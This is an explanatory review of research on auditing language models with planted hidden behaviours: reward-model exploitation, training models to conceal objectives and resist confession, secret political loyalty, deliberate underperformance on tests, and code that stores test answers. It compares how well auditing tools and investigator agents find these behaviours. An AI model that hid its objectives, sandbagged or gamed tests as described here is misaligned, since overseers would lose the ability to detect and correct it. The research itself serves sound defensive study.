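Causal inference also lacks known answers to test against, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. To test estimation methods, researchers therefore often take real patient records and simulate both outcomes with a formula, so that they know the true effect. Their choice of formula can determine which method performs best.

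Take three untreated patients with severity scores of 0, 1 and 2, and three treated patients with scores of 1, 2 and 3. One method fits a straight line to the outcomes in each group and subtracts one line from the other. A second method compares treated and untreated patients with the same score and assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. Here are the effects they estimate for patients with scores of 1 and 2, under two formulas in which x is the severity score:

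| Simulated outcomes | True effects | Two lines | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated x², treated x² + 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Untreated x, treated 3x | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

Each method is exactly right under one formula and off by 1 for both patients under the other. Adding more real patients wouldn't show which formula is closer to the truth, because their outcomes would still come from a formula.

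Planted rules can favour an auditing method in the same way. *Pando* includes a simple program that generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and has them vote on each new input. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1% without explanations, higher than every white-box tool except RelP and gradients. It had an advantage because it was designed for the planted rules, which were trees of depth 4 or less. Logistic regression, which assumes a weighted sum of the inputs, scored only 63.5% on two of the scenarios. It could well score higher than the tree program on labels like those of Verghese and colleagues, which do come from a weighted sum.

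The design may also partly explain why gradients succeeded. Each field has its own words in the prompt, so a tool that scores words can identify the right field directly. If a rule depended on whether a message sounds impatient, the evidence might be spread over the whole text, and a list of word scores would be much harder to turn into a rule. Researchers can test for this by planting several families of rules, including some that don't correspond to particular words, and reporting each tool's score separately for each family.

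## Planted behaviours and objectives in conversational models

A disposition such as flattering the user has no exact definition, unlike a planted loan rule, so someone has to judge whether a tool's output describes it correctly. In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted triggers that a person could recognise in image models, and scored each tool by whether people who saw its output could identify the trigger. Researchers now run similar tests on chatbots, where the planted function may be a habit, a preference or an aim that affects answers on many subjects.

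### An objective or a list of habits

Developers often fine-tune chatbots with a reward model, a second network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted the aim of exploiting such mistakes in Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku.

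The researchers invented 52 errors in how reward models score answers. For example, reward models supposedly favour recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor. They trained the chatbot on generated documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that present these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and left the other five out of this second stage.

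The researchers define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones that training did not cover. Exploiting the 47 errors used in training doesn't establish this, because the model might have learned 47 separate behaviours. They therefore measured how often it exploited the other five, as a share of the answers in which it could have done so. After training on the documents alone, this rate was about the same as in the original model. It rose substantially after training on the 47, although that training did not reward exploiting the other five.

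A second test described new errors in the prompt. The model received several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error, such as a preference for code formatting, and then answered a question about a different article. The researchers measured how often the answer followed the new preference and subtracted the rate for articles that attributed preferences to someone else, such as mathematicians. The difference was close to zero in the original model and rose during training on the 47 errors.

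These results support an objective only if simpler explanations predict something else:

| What the model might have learned | Five untrained errors | Same training without the documents | New error described in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 separate habits | No rise | No rise | No effect |
| A general tendency to add odd things | Rise | Same rise | No effect |
| Following any stated preference | Rise | No rise | Same effect for anyone's preference |
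| Doing what reward models favour | Rise | No rise | Larger effect for reward models |

The last row fits best. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the model showed these behaviours much less, so most of the generalisation seems to depend on the information about reward models in those documents. Just one or two of the five errors could raise the average, but the researchers got similar results when they left out two other sets of five.

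The tests don't rule out the possibility that the model learned to act out whatever it reads about AI systems, without any tendency to seek high scores. The articles about reward models were about AI, while the articles about mathematicians or academic reviewers were about people. An article about chatbots that use code formatting even though reward models give it lower scores would distinguish the two explanations. The model should avoid the formatting if it seeks high scores, and use it if it acts out descriptions of AI.

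### Four teams look for the objective

Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to reveal its objective, then gave the model to four teams who did not know the objective. The teams first investigated freely. Marks and colleagues planned to then ask them why the model tends to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself, which was one of the five untrained errors. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

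| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which were about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million texts in a collection. Team 1's only member gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse-autoencoder features became active. One feature responded to texts about reward-model errors and led the team member to the documents.

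Team 3 wrote opening words for the model's answers, sampled hundreds of completions, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by searching for an invented person's name that the text generator had overused. Marks and colleagues regard the overused name as an accident of the set-up, but think the team would have succeeded without it.

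Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. In principle, it could have got the information from the model, which describes the errors in detail when asked about the Oxford study, but the team didn't know about the study.

The game can't establish that teams succeeded because they had access to the model's internals. No team had the weights without the data, and team 3 had the weights but never used them, so access to the data could explain all three successes. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search for texts with similar meanings would have led the fastest team to the same documents. The teams also differed in size and background, and only team 4 consisted entirely of people from outside Anthropic.

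Even the count of three is less solid than it looks. Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team, which the organisers split after one researcher solved the problem in 90 minutes. If one of the three planned teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the team without data. (Objectives that no document spells out raise a further doubt about how far the result carries over.)

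People who have learned the answer can't play again, so a game like this can compare only a few tools. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues made it repeatable in 2025 by replacing the human teams with automated agents that investigate the same model. The game still tested tools on only one model with one objective.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench extends the approach to 14 behaviours. One model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but responds normally to other people. Another becomes more and more cheerful as a conversation goes on. A third writes programs that appear to solve impossible problems but only store the answers to the tests.

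Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about a fictional chatbot that has it. According to their March 2026 post, the models trained on conversations then confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and the models trained on documents in response to about 51%. They also gave each model either weaker or stronger training against confession, which makes four models for each behaviour. In the first release, the stronger training reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

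The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each configuration, or 896 audits per configuration. An audit succeeds if any of the investigator's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits (%) |
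|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the answer), with a helper | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the first two of these tools, the audited model continues ordinary text or writes what a user might say, instead of answering as a chatbot. The helper is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the tools did no better than chat alone, so the gain came from using them widely and systematically.

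The best tool, continuing plain text with a helper, did far better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. On conversation-trained models, the tools improved only modestly on chat alone, and none by more than 2.1 points with the stronger training. The document-trained models had learned the behaviour from plain text, so the tool's high score on them may partly reflect how the researchers planted it.

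White-box tools gave an even less consistent picture. These were two ways of pushing activations in a chosen direction, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Averaged over all five, their effect on the success rate was:

| Way of planting | Training against confession | Change compared with chat alone (percentage points) |
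|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Researchers would have recommended white-box tools if their benchmark had contained only the first kind of model, and advised against them if it had contained only the last kind. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a model with a natural hidden objective.

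Results also differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In its document-trained version with the weaker training, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 using sparse autoencoders, 14 using activation oracles and 15 using prefilling with a helper. But no white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Having the model write user messages worked, because some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained one.

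### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

As in *Pando*, an auditor may have good evidence and still miss the planted function. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the quality of the evidence separately, by showing a tool's outputs to a language model that had been told the planted behaviour and asking whether each output pointed to it. This is much easier than the investigator's task of thinking of the behaviour in the first place. Cywiński and colleagues studied models that each keep a secret, such as a hidden instruction. They also compared tools without an investigating agent, so their results don't show whether an agent would have used the tools well.

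Sometimes the investigator hardly uses the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue plain text, the investigator never used this tool, so it could have helped in at most one third. On behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed in document-trained models, only about 15% of audits with the plain version succeeded.

Tools can also distract the investigator. With Petri's summaries, it sent the model about a third as many messages of its own. In half of these audits, it used those messages to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. The effect differed by behaviour. With Petri, the investigator found a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information from people who might harm animals, the figure fell from 60 with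 chat alone to 37 with Petri. Pushing activations towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have.

In other audits, the investigator saw the evidence but misread it. For the model that stores test answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another model becoming more cheerful, and the investigator called it flattery.

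A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean that the tool found nothing, or that the investigator didn't use it or drew the wrong conclusion. This matters when choosing a tool, because a more capable investigator could fix the last two problems but not the first. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Objectives that the reference models lack

Other tools search for a planted objective by comparing models instead of questioning one. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, start with four open language models. They train one shared dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations that all four produce for the same texts. To audit a fifth model, they fit a linear map D from these features to the new model's activations and keep what is left over:

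r(x) = h(x) − D z(x)

Here h(x) denotes the fifth model's activations on a text x, and z(x) denotes the features computed from the four reference models. The remainder r(x) is the part of h(x) that the reference features do not predict. Wu and Che train a second, smaller set of features on this remainder and look there for anything unique to the audited model.

Wu and Che tested the method on Mistral and Qwen models, leaving the audited model out of the reference group each time. In each they planted three objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, arguing for the epicycles of ancient astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody god. The method ranked the planted objective as the top feature in all six runs. Neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a tool that compares two models did this on Mistral. When Wu and Che intervened on the remainder, the models stopped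 showing the planted objectives entirely, which is evidence that the models used what the method had found.

The ranking is more impressive because the remainder contains a lot of other material: the reference features left about 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained, and 73% in Qwen's. Still, six successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%, even if the runs are independent.

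The larger limitation is that Wu and Che planted the objectives only in the audited models, and the method is designed to find differences from the reference models. If all five models had learned to flatter users because people rate flattery highly, the reference features could predict the fifth model's flattery, and the subtraction would remove it from the remainder. Planting the same dessert brand in one, then two, then three of the reference models would show how quickly it loses its top ranking.

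### What the tools report when nothing was planted

All four teams in the auditing game examined the same planted model, so the game gives no false-alarm rate. AuditBench's success rates also come only from planted models, and its format makes false alarms hard to detect because the investigator gives ten guesses regardless of what it finds. Even with the best tool, if each successful audit contained one correct guess, only 5.8% of all guesses would be correct. Some of the other guesses may describe real behaviours of the base model, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. Someone auditing an ordinary model would also receive ten guesses, but would have no judge to identify any correct ones.

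An investigator could score well without examining the model. If it always made the same ten guesses and five of them matched behaviours in the benchmark, it would succeed on 5 of 14 behaviours, or 36%, which is almost exactly the score for chat alone. The real investigator did more than guess, since it succeeded on one behaviour in anywhere from 1 to 15 of 16 audits, depending on the tool. But auditing the unmodified Llama model in the same way would show how often the investigator reports flattery in a model that nobody trained to flatter.

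Sheshadri and colleagues checked for behaviours they had not planted by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts. They could reproduce only one of the behaviours it flagged, which came from an error in the training data. They corrected the error, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The other flagged behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses. A single transcript can therefore suggest a disposition that the model doesn't have.

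In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to one politician in Qwen models of three sizes, and audited both these models and the three originals. They also gave the auditor five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both who the politician was and the circumstances in which the loyalty appears.

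With fixed prompts, Lamerton and Roger found no false alarms in the originals at any step. Each model gave 150 responses per step, so the true rate could still be about 2%. This result also depended on people checking the responses. Across all the models, planted and clean, an automated judge flagged 106 responses, but only 71 revealed the loyalty.

Petri, which writes its own prompts and adapts them during a conversation, did worse on clean models. At the first four steps, its scores for planted and original models were largely indistinguishable. At the last step, people read 20 conversations with each model and counted those containing behaviour that looked loyal. For the smallest model size, they counted 8 with the planted model and 14 with the original.

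Each rate is based on 20 conversations, which is too few to conclude that a positive result is evidence against a planted loyalty in this model, even though the point estimates imply it (the 95% intervals are about 22% to 61% and 48% to 85%). But the high rate in the original model is a serious problem for the test. An auditor who knows what loyal behaviour looks like can write extreme prompts that draw it out of a model with no loyalty. Telling an auditor more can therefore raise the false-alarm rate as well as the sensitivity.

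Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use other planted models as controls in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to set off a rare planted behaviour, the copy should learn everything except that behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations still differ.

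They use the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model. One suspect has a planted reaction to people obsessed with Harry Potter, and another deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests. Prompts about Harry Potter should stand out in the first model but not the second. If they stood out in both, the cause would probably be something in the prompts themselves, such as unusual names.

Haselhorst and colleagues score a ranking by giving more credit for relevant groups near the top. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when third and 0.15 when hundredth. Rankings for eight models with planted triggers scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. For a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, the one relevant group came first. However, the same language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance,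 and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the planted triggers.

Models with unrelated planted behaviours can show that a group of prompts doesn't stand out in every model, but they can't replace a suspect model with nothing planted. Some group will rank first even in a model with nothing planted, and if an auditor treats the top 5% as suspicious, 26 of the 518 groups will qualify in every model. To find out how large a difference has to be to count as evidence, researchers could fine-tune several models on harmless data, run the whole procedure on each, and record the largest difference they get.

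## Traces and damage left by the training that plants a function

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples about one subject changes more than the behaviour researchers want to plant. The subject can leave a trace in the activations that is readable even when the model processes unrelated text, and a tool can score well by finding that trace. The training can also damage the model, for example by making its answers repetitive or its explanations empty, and a tool may then miss a function it would have found in an undamaged model. A tool's success rate may therefore be both inflated by traces and lowered by damage.

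### A planted subject in unrelated text

Model diffing means comparing the internals of a trained model with those of its base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple form of it on 33 model organisms. They ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. At each of these positions they took the average difference:

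δ = average over texts of (h′ − h)

Here h′ is the fine-tuned model's activation and h is the base model's. What both models represent about a particular web page cancels out, while anything that fine-tuning added to the activations on every text remains.

The researchers read δ in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts δ into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats words, and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained to express a love of cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The second adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model generates text. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about cat coffee, and a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens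 were relevant to the planted subject, depending on the model and the type of planting.

Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice in one area, six had been trained to play a game in which they hide a word, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. An automated investigator had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, an answer that named only the general topic received a 2, and higher grades required specific facts.

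| What the investigator received | Grade 2 or higher (% of models) | Grade 4 or higher (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

The advantage over black-box questioning is large, but much of it comes from identifying the topic. Fine-tuning on correct cake recipes would presumably leave a similar trace to fine-tuning on false ones, so an investigator who reports "cake baking" has described the training data without finding anything wrong with the model. Under the third premise, planted and comparison models must differ only in the function, so the comparison models here would have to be trained on just as many documents with correct recipes.

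### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′

P keeps the part of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose a layer has two numbers and δ points along the first. If h = (1, 3) and h′ = (5, 2), then h̃ = (1, 2).

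If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, and loss on web text fell in two. In the third, a Gemma model, loss on web text rose slightly, by about as much as when the researchers made the same replacement along unrelated directions. The results therefore give good support to the overfitting explanation in two models and are unclear in the third. The test also doesn't show that δ produces the false statements, because knowing that a document is about cakes helps predict its words whether its claims are true or false.

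Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after fine-tuning for a particular field, and little or no trace after the kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. They also repeated the audit on five false-fact models in each of two sizes, this time subtracting the activations of the model before its chat training. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the investigator did about as well as before. Fine-tuning on a single subject had evidently left a much clearer mark than the broad training before it.

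Minder and colleagues reduced the traces by mixing increasing amounts of unrelated web text with 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 texts reduced the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no investigator averaged a grade above 2. In the smallest Llama model, 4,000 texts brought the trace down to the level of the base model but also weakened the false facts. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to learn.

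### One behaviour, seven ways of planting it

If the trace comes from the training method, the same behaviour should be easier or harder to find depending on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless behaviours. One group of models gives eight pieces of false advice about baking cakes, another favours Italian food, and a third mentions submarines whenever the subject is military. The October version covers 61 models built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two small open models with about a billion parameters each. It also adds 96 models that learned a behaviour from another model's answers. The July version had 54 models, none of which learned this way.

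Three of the training methods differ in the kind of example they use:

- Conversation training makes the model imitate answers that show the behaviour.
- Document training uses texts, such as news articles and advertisements, in which the behaviour is embedded indirectly.
- Preference training gives the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does this without a separate reward model.

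The researchers applied each of these to a finished model, once with the planted examples alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they planted the behaviour during the model's original preference training. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could alter a small part of its 378,301 preference pairs and rerun the whole stage. For Italian food, they rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the pairs, or roughly 4,500. For the other two behaviours, planted pairs made up 1.8% and 2.4% of the data. Gemma's original data are not public, so its models went through the OLMo preference stage as an extra step. No part of this training concentrates on one subject, so it more closely imitates a preference that enters by accident through the data.

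A model that shows its planted behaviour more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models showed each behaviour about equally often. They measured this as the share of answers to 435 relevant prompts in which a language model detected the behaviour. Almost all the models in the main comparison came within 6 percentage points of the one planted during the original preference training. The behaviour appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers to 1,000 unrelated prompts. They left out the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess the behaviour in the OLMo versions from ordinary answers.

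### What remains when behaviour is equally strong

The logit lens shows how much can still differ. The researchers applied it to the activation differences on ordinary chat data and added up the probability that it gave to tokens related to submarines. These are the results for the last layer of the OLMo submarine models:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Answers that mention submarines (%) | Probability on submarine-related tokens (%) |
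|---|---|---|
| Within the original preference training | 80.5 | 3.4 |
| Later preference training, mixed | 77.5 | 9.5 |
| Later preference training, unmixed | 74.9 | 20.8 |
| Conversation training, mixed | 76.6 | 16.2 |
| Conversation training, unmixed | 75.2 | 68.7 |

The readings differ by a factor of 20, although the models show the behavior about equally strongly. The model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest reading. A benchmark built only from the models in the last row would make the logit lens look excellent.

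The ranking of methods also changes with the behaviour. For false cake facts, the document-trained models had the highest last-layer readings, at 2.1% and 2.4%, and every other OLMo model was below 0.1%. Researchers therefore can't calibrate a training method's difficulty on one behaviour and assume the same difficulty for another.

Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, gave an investigator enough information to identify the behaviour in 41.1% of judgements on average. The figure was 10.8% for models whose behaviour was planted as part of the original preference training. These models also had the lowest or second-lowest scores when the researchers steered with activation differences, across all three behaviours and both base models. The logit lens on Italian food was an exception. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tested only on Gemma models, were of little use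 on unrelated prompts. Only one of 12 models gave a reading above the level expected from noise, and only narrowly (0.062 against 0.057).

These results depend heavily on having the base model for comparison. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the fine-tuned model's activations alone, the 68.7% in the table fell to about 0.001%. Auditors often have no clean earlier version of a model whose activations they can subtract.

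Random variation in training seems too small to explain the differences between methods. Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo cake model three times, with the data in a different order each time, and the scores varied much less between these repeats than between methods. However, cake facts are generally hard to find with these tools, so the repeats might have varied more for another behaviour. Submarine models trained on fully generated data were also generally harder to audit than those trained on adapted existing data, even with the same method and a similar behaviour rate.

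The match in behaviour is not perfect. For Italian food, the OLMo models' rates run from 9.2% to 14.5%, and the model without the planted function already scores 3.0%. The training added 6.2 points in one case and 11.5 in another, although both rates are within the 6-point margin. Models with equal rates can also behave differently, since one might mention submarines in passing and another throughout its answer. The July summary of *The Model Organism Lottery* raises this possibility. The paper's finding is strongest for the submarine models, where it would be hard to attribute a 20-fold difference to a few points in the behaviour rate.

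### Learning the behaviour from another model

Planting a behaviour during the original preference training requires that training's data and about four hours on four high-end processors for each model. The researchers used the 96 additional models to test a less demanding method, distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher" model that has the planted behaviour. They always used different base models for teacher and student, because a student with the same base model can pick up preferences from answers that seem unrelated to them. They matched each student's behaviour rate to its teacher's.

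| How the teacher acquired the behaviour | Accuracy with activation oracles on the students (%) |
|---|---|
| Conversation training | 28.9 |
| Document training | 21.7 |
| Preference training, including within the original stage | 5.6 |

Students averaged 16.3% across all these teachers, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. One possible reason is that students were trained only on the teacher's answers, which otherwise resemble a normal chatbot's, and not on the unusual text that the researchers wrote to plant the behaviour. Students of preference-trained teachers were at least as hard to audit as models whose behaviour was planted during the original preference training.

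Distillation alone doesn't guarantee a hard test. Some teachers hadn't been trained to show the behaviour and were only following an instruction in their prompt. Their students were relatively easy for activation oracles to read, though some also showed the behaviour in unrelated answers, at rates of up to 3.2%.

### Conflicting results on mixing

Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that mixing in unrelated data reliably hides a planted behaviour. They compared eight pairs of OLMo models trained with and without the unrelated data. Accuracy with activation oracles fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two, and stayed about the same in four. Logit lens readings did show some tendency to be lower in the mixed models. Those models were trained on one unrelated example for each example used to plant the behaviour, ten times the ratio that was enough to reduce traces in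 the study by Minder and colleagues.

The difference may come from what each group held constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents fixed, and in one model the extra text weakened the false facts along with the trace. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate fixed, which could require more planted examples. Their preference-trained OLMo cake model was trained on 2,688 planted pairs without mixing. With mixing, it was trained on 13,504 pairs, and about half of these were planted, roughly two and a half times as many as without mixing. The additional planted pairs may have restored some of the trace that the unrelated data would otherwise have removed.

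This can't be the whole explanation, because some mixed models saw fewer planted examples than their unmixed counterparts. The two groups also used different kinds of training and unrelated data. About 36% of the main dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing were duplicates. The safer conclusion is that a mixed model isn't necessarily a harder test than an unmixed one, and that benchmark builders have to measure the difference.

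### Checking that the planted model still works

A low score can also have an explanation that has nothing to do with how well the behaviour is hidden. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should test whether a planted model still resembles the model they started with. They propose three criteria:

| Criterion | What to measure | Desired result |
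|---|---|---|
| Installation | How often the behaviour appears with its trigger, and how often without it | High with the trigger, low without it |
| Capability | Accuracy on knowledge tests and quality of ordinary chat answers | Same as the base model |
| Naturalness | How often a judge can tell the model's reasoning from the base model's | 50%, which is chance |
| | Share of tokens read from the activation differences that name the planted subject | 0% |

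Measuring the model's behaviour with and without the trigger tests the first premise, that the model computes the planted function. Suppose researchers want a medical model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A model that gives everyone this diagnosis would show the behaviour in 100% of women, even though its answer doesn't depend on the patient's sex. Running the same cases without the trigger would expose the failure.

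Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 of the *Pando* models, 20 for each depth of decision tree. The no-explanation models had learned to reply with a single word, so they could fail to give a reason when asked for one. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the base model's, and their reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, on a scale where 100% means a judge can't distinguish it from the base model's reasoning. The researchers then retrained all 80 with preference training, using the same base model and trees. Knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of the reasoning all improved significantly.

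They next ran nine auditing tools on both sets of models to see whether the tools worked better on the less damaged ones. Changes in the validation scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that gained most in knowledge and chat quality. This result is unlikely to be an accident of testing nine tools (p ≪ 0.001), but it is a correlation, and something else that changed during retraining may have improved both the scores and the logit lens's results.

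In the original *Pando* experiments, the logit lens added almost nothing to what an investigator could learn from examples. Results from the retrained models suggest that damage to the original models may have contributed to this. If so, researchers who blame the tool alone could abandon a method that would work better on an undamaged model.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Logit lens readings correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, chat quality at 0.61, and naturalness of reasoning at 0.58. In one comparison, a damaged cake model repeated itself in ordinary conversation, while another with the same behaviour rate answered normally. Cake-related tokens appeared more often in the logit lens readings of the normal model. The 19 models share only three behaviours, though, so they provide less independent evidence than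 19 models with different behaviours would.

These models also show that traces and damage need not occur together. Training on conversations mixed with chat data reduced chat quality and made the reasoning less natural. Document training left more readable traces, particularly of the cake facts. If a tool performs better on the document-trained models, the traces may be helping it, damage to the conversation-trained models may be hindering it, or both may be true.

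### Planted bias in medical answers

Wang and colleagues also built models with a failure that a medical chatbot might plausibly acquire. They planted three demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B. The biases are towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses.

For evaluation, the researchers used real multiple-choice questions from four public collections, in versions with and without the relevant demographic feature. For training, a language model wrote 1,500 similar questions with the feature and 500 without it for each bias. Training favoured the biased answer when the feature was present and the original answer when it was absent, so that the model would learn to apply the bias only to the intended patients. The researchers trained only the choice of answer and left the model to produce its own reasoning when asked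 to think step by step.

Among models that had learned the bias well enough, preference training preserved more medical knowledge than training them to imitate the biased answers. Medical accuracy was 0.10 to 0.17 higher with preference training, on a scale where the base model scores 1.

Mixing in ordinary chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the added data, and bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Even without mixing, the activation differences revealed almost nothing about the bias, perhaps because the training targets were answer choices rather than long documents about one subject. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless it is needed for another reason.

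They then had an automated investigator audit 163 of these models. The investigator started with ten biased answers from each model and could ask questions or request the output of a white-box tool. The race bias was easiest to find, followed by the gender bias and the age bias. Black-box success correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias when it gave a biased answer. White-box tools helped with the race bias, but pushing activations towards honesty lowered scores for the age bias by 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

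Healthier models revealed more of the planted bias in some cases and less in others. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. Among the race-bias models, those with better medical accuracy produced more tokens related to the bias (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender-bias models, those with better chat quality produced fewer (−0.40). Damage can therefore hide a planted function or expose it, so researchers can't correct an audit score by assuming that the effect always goes in one direction. Many of the 163 models are versions of the same three biases with different training settings, so the correlations are less certain than the number of models suggests.

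### Moving the weights back towards the base model

One way to repair some of the damage is to take a weighted average of the fine-tuned model and its base model. For every weight W, Wang and colleagues calculate:

W(merged) = (1 − q) × W(base) + q × W(fine-tuned)

This gives the base model at q = 0 and the fine-tuned model at q = 1. For example, a weight that is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 after fine-tuning becomes 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66 at q = 0.8.

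Merging works if it reduces the damage before it removes the planted behaviour. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour rate was 0.72 before merging and stayed between 0.74 and 0.76 down to q = 0.8, but fell below the researchers' threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. Over the whole range of q, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the base model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1.0. The largest improvements came when little of the planted behaviour was left, so only part of the gain is available at q = 0.8. Still, merging gave the best combined score for each of the three biases.

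Merging is less certain to remove a trace. It shrinks every weight change by the same factor, so the activation difference may become smaller but keep much the same direction. A tool that enlarges the difference before reading it, like the steering method of Minder and colleagues, might still find the planted subject.

### Training text that comes out unprompted

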